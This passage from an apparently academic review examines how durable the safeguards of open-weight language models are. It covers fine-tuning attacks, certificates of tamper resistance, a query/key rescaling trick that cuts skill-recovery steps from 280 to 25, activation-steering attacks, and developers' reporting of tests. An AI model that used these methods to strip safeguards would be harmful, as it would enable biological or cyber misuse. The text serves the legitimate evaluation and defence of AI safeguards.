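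*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examines defences of this kind, including TAR, and recommends that researchers limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threat models that they have examined rigorously. Casper and colleagues, who cite this paper among others, write that defences consistently prove weaker when other teams attack them. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best defences last for several hundred steps under other teams' attacks.

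O'Brien and colleagues used a much larger fine-tuning budget in *Deep Ignorance*, up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. For a model pretrained on a trillion tokens, that would be 0.03% of the original training, far below the point at which Tamirisa and colleagues expect an attacker to train a new model from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* also tests an attack without fine-tuning, in which a textbook is placed in the prompt, but this changes the model's input and not its activations.

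In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other open-weight models. They wanted to estimate how much harm the weights make possible, rather than test a defence. This requires a strong attack, because a weak one would make the model look safer than it is.

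### Certificates of tamper resistance

All these tests leave open whether a better attack exists. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define what a guarantee would have to look like. For a fine-tuning attack A on released weights θ, let τ(θ; A) be the number of updates until the expected loss on the harmful task falls to some threshold ε. A certificate is a lower bound B on this number, computed from a property γ of the released model:

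$$B(\gamma(\theta))\ \le\ \inf_{A\in\mathfrak{A}}\ \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;A)$$

𝔄 is the set of attacks that the certificate covers. If 𝔄 contains a single attack, the certificate is attack-relative, and might guarantee that one optimiser with one learning rate needs at least 5,000 updates. If 𝔄 contains a family of attacks, the certificate is robust and has to hold for the fastest attack in the family. A robust certificate uses the same minimum as the cheapest-route rule, but takes it only over fine-tuning attacks and counts it in updates. Rosati and colleagues point out that a certificate about compute would also have to include any compute the attacker uses before fine-tuning starts.

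A natural candidate for γ is the amount of harmful information left in the model. Rosati and colleagues measure it as mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are statistically independent. They prove that even zero information does not guarantee slow recovery, using a model with a single parameter a. The input X is +1 or −1, the correct answer is X itself, and the model outputs aX. The developer releases it with a = 0, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is

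$$L(a)=\tfrac12(a-1)^2$$

whose slope at a = 0 is −1. One gradient step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is now always right. The information was absent, but the input feature was in place and the model could learn the task immediately.

The same paper shows that the speed of fine-tuning depends on how the developer writes down the weights. Suppose a model multiplies two weights, a and b, and only their product affects the output. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same model. A small gradient step of size η changes the product by approximately

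$$\Delta(ab)\approx-\eta\,g\,(a^2+b^2)$$

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product. The factor a² + b² is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the other, so the same step moves the output 50 times as far. Attention has this structure, because it depends only on products of queries and keys. An attacker can enlarge one and shrink the other in a single pass over the weights, without data or training, and the model's answers stay exactly the same.

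Rosati and colleagues had removed a skill from a small language model, and this rescaling cut the number of steps needed to recover it from 280 to 25. The comparison is a single run, but both versions of the model contained the same information, so a certificate based on information would have to give them the same lower bound, which could be at most 25 steps.

They also rescaled the *Deep Ignorance* models and fine-tuned them for 293 updates on questions from WMDP's biology section, three times each:

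| Model | Updates until 60% training accuracy (median) | Final training accuracy | Final accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper resistance of the filtered model is an artefact of how its weights are written, and that filtering may have little or no effect once an attacker corrects for this. The training accuracies fit this conclusion, but the results on held-out questions fit it less well and matter more, because a model can raise its training accuracy by memorising answers that the attacker supplied. On the held-out questions, rescaling narrowed the gap between the two models from 14.7 points to 6.0, although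 the remaining difference is uncertain with three runs each. The comparison also pairs the fast version of the filtered model with the unfiltered model as released, whereas a robust comparison, as the paper defines it, needs the fastest version of both. The runs lasted only 293 updates, compared with 10,000 in the original study.

The experiment establishes that the number of steps measured on the released weights depends on the attack. A developer could make a model look more resistant by rescaling it before release, as the slow version of the unfiltered model shows, and an informed attacker could undo the rescaling with almost no effort.

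Rosati and colleagues say that removing information can still slow an attack, and that their results do not undermine limits on what a model can reveal at inference time. Filtering can therefore protect against ablation and steering, which cannot draw out knowledge the model lacks, even where it gives no guarantee against fine-tuning.

### Whether the norm could stand in for cost

The best argument for reporting norms is that the size of the change needed to break a model might correlate with the resources needed to break it. If so, a developer could measure that size in an afternoon and use it to estimate C, even if no attacker has to stay under a cap.

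Let ρ₅₀ be the smallest relative size of change at which the best attack gets correct answers to half of the unseen tasks. A search that moves a vector a fixed distance per step needs more steps to make a larger change, so a defence that raises ρ₅₀ would force this attacker to use more compute. Che and colleagues provide some indirect support for this idea, since their capped attacks tended to succeed on the same models as text attacks. However, they compared success rates at fixed budgets and did not compare the size of the change with the compute needed to find it.

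The attacker can also take longer steps, or find a direction once and multiply it by 100, which takes one multiplication per entry. For a given model, large changes may even take less computation to find than small ones. The long random shifts that Gu and colleagues added often broke refusals without any gradients, while finding a very small change that does the same usually requires a search.

The rescaling experiments show more directly that the norm cannot predict how many steps a particular fine-tuning attack needs. Rescaling queries and keys does not change how the model responds to any change in its embeddings or residual stream, so both versions of the scrubbed model must have the same ρ₅₀, yet one needed 280 fine-tuning steps and the other 25. The norm could still track how many steps the most efficient attack needs, since an attacker can convert either version into the other.

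To settle the matter, researchers would have to measure, for each of many models, the share of unseen tasks on which the model complies and the share it answers correctly as the relative size ρ increases. They would vary ρ from 0.01 to about 100, where further length changes little at the next block. They would need both measures because compliance could keep rising while the answers turn into nonsense.

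Each curve would need two versions, one where the attacker may use any change up to size ρ and one where the change has exactly size ρ. The second would show where the answers begin to deteriorate. Researchers would also have to spend the same compute on the search at every point, since otherwise a curve could rise because of a longer search rather than a larger change.

They would then estimate C for the same models, using the cheapest attacks they can find, including fine-tuning, and check whether models with a high ρ₅₀ also have a high C. The models would have to come from different developers and use different defences, because successive versions of one model are not independent evidence. If models with a tenfold higher ρ₅₀ regularly had a much higher C, the developer's test would be worth reporting, but the report should give the perturbation size at which the model broke instead of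 a pass at 5%. If the two rankings differed, a norm would be of little use for describing this attacker, even as a proxy.

### What developers test and report

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote a recent risk framework with Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models (Tse and colleagues). Under the framework, developers should simulate tampering before release in areas where misuse could be severe. The attacks should include malicious fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights and changes to the activations. For safeguards built into the weights, the framework lists a wider range, including steering, pruning, quantisation and merging the model with another.

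The result informs the decision about release. A full open-weight release requires the remaining risk to be broadly acceptable for both the model and the modified versions others may make. For models with a higher but tolerable risk, the framework suggests staged or restricted access. Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3 in 2026. Security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.AI widened access through an API, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

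This meets the demand to cover many routes better than a fine-tuning test alone does. But the framework doesn't set how many steps, hours or dollars each simulated attack should use, so two developers could follow it with very different budgets and get results that can't be compared. Casper and colleagues make a related complaint that the field hasn't agreed whether to measure budgets in tokens, steps, compute or effort.

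Few developers have reported testing their models under tampering. Casper and colleagues identified the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025 and examined the documentation for each one's most popular model family from that year. Only OpenAI reported such a test, for gpt-oss. The other nine, whose models included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5, did not mention one, and none of the ten mentioned training for tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may run a test without reporting it.

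Other reviews from 2025 support this. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found no sign in public documents that developers comprehensively evaluate what their open-weight models can do with the safeguards removed. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. These reviews predate the framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI, so they do not show whether practice has improved since.

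### What the attacker could get elsewhere

Even a low security level does not by itself make a release harmful. If another model already gives the same help for less, the attacker gains nothing from the new one. The comparison follows from the cheapest-route rule:

$$\Delta_u=\min_{M'\ \text{available}} C_u(M')\;-\;C_u(M)$$

A positive Δ is the amount by which the new release M lowers the attacker's cost. In the invented example, the new model costs $20.50 to break. If an older model answers half of the same tasks correctly for $15, Δ is negative and the release changes nothing for this attacker. If the attacker needs 55% and the older model never exceeds 50%, no amount of spending on the older model is enough, and the release matters a great deal.

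Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, with both open-weight and proprietary models as the baseline, and note that most evaluations still don't make it systematically. They would require the most intensive testing and an outside audit for an open-weight model that exceeds the best closed ones, and much lighter measures for a model well below them. The gpt-oss study by Wallace and colleagues is an early example of the comparison, but its baselines are from August 2025. Open-weight models have advanced since then, so the result could be different today.

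The modified versions of older models belong in the baseline too, since an attacker can download them. Jailbreaks of closed models also belong there until the provider blocks them.

One objection is that this standard lets the least careful developer decide what counts as acceptable. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. After that, every later model of similar ability adds little risk by comparison, whatever its safeguards.

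Small additions also accumulate. If each new release lowers the attacker's cost by 10%, each reduction looks minor, but after ten releases the cost has fallen to 35% of its original level. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend at regular intervals as well as each release. A developer would compute Δ twice, once against the models available today and once against those available on a fixed date in the past.
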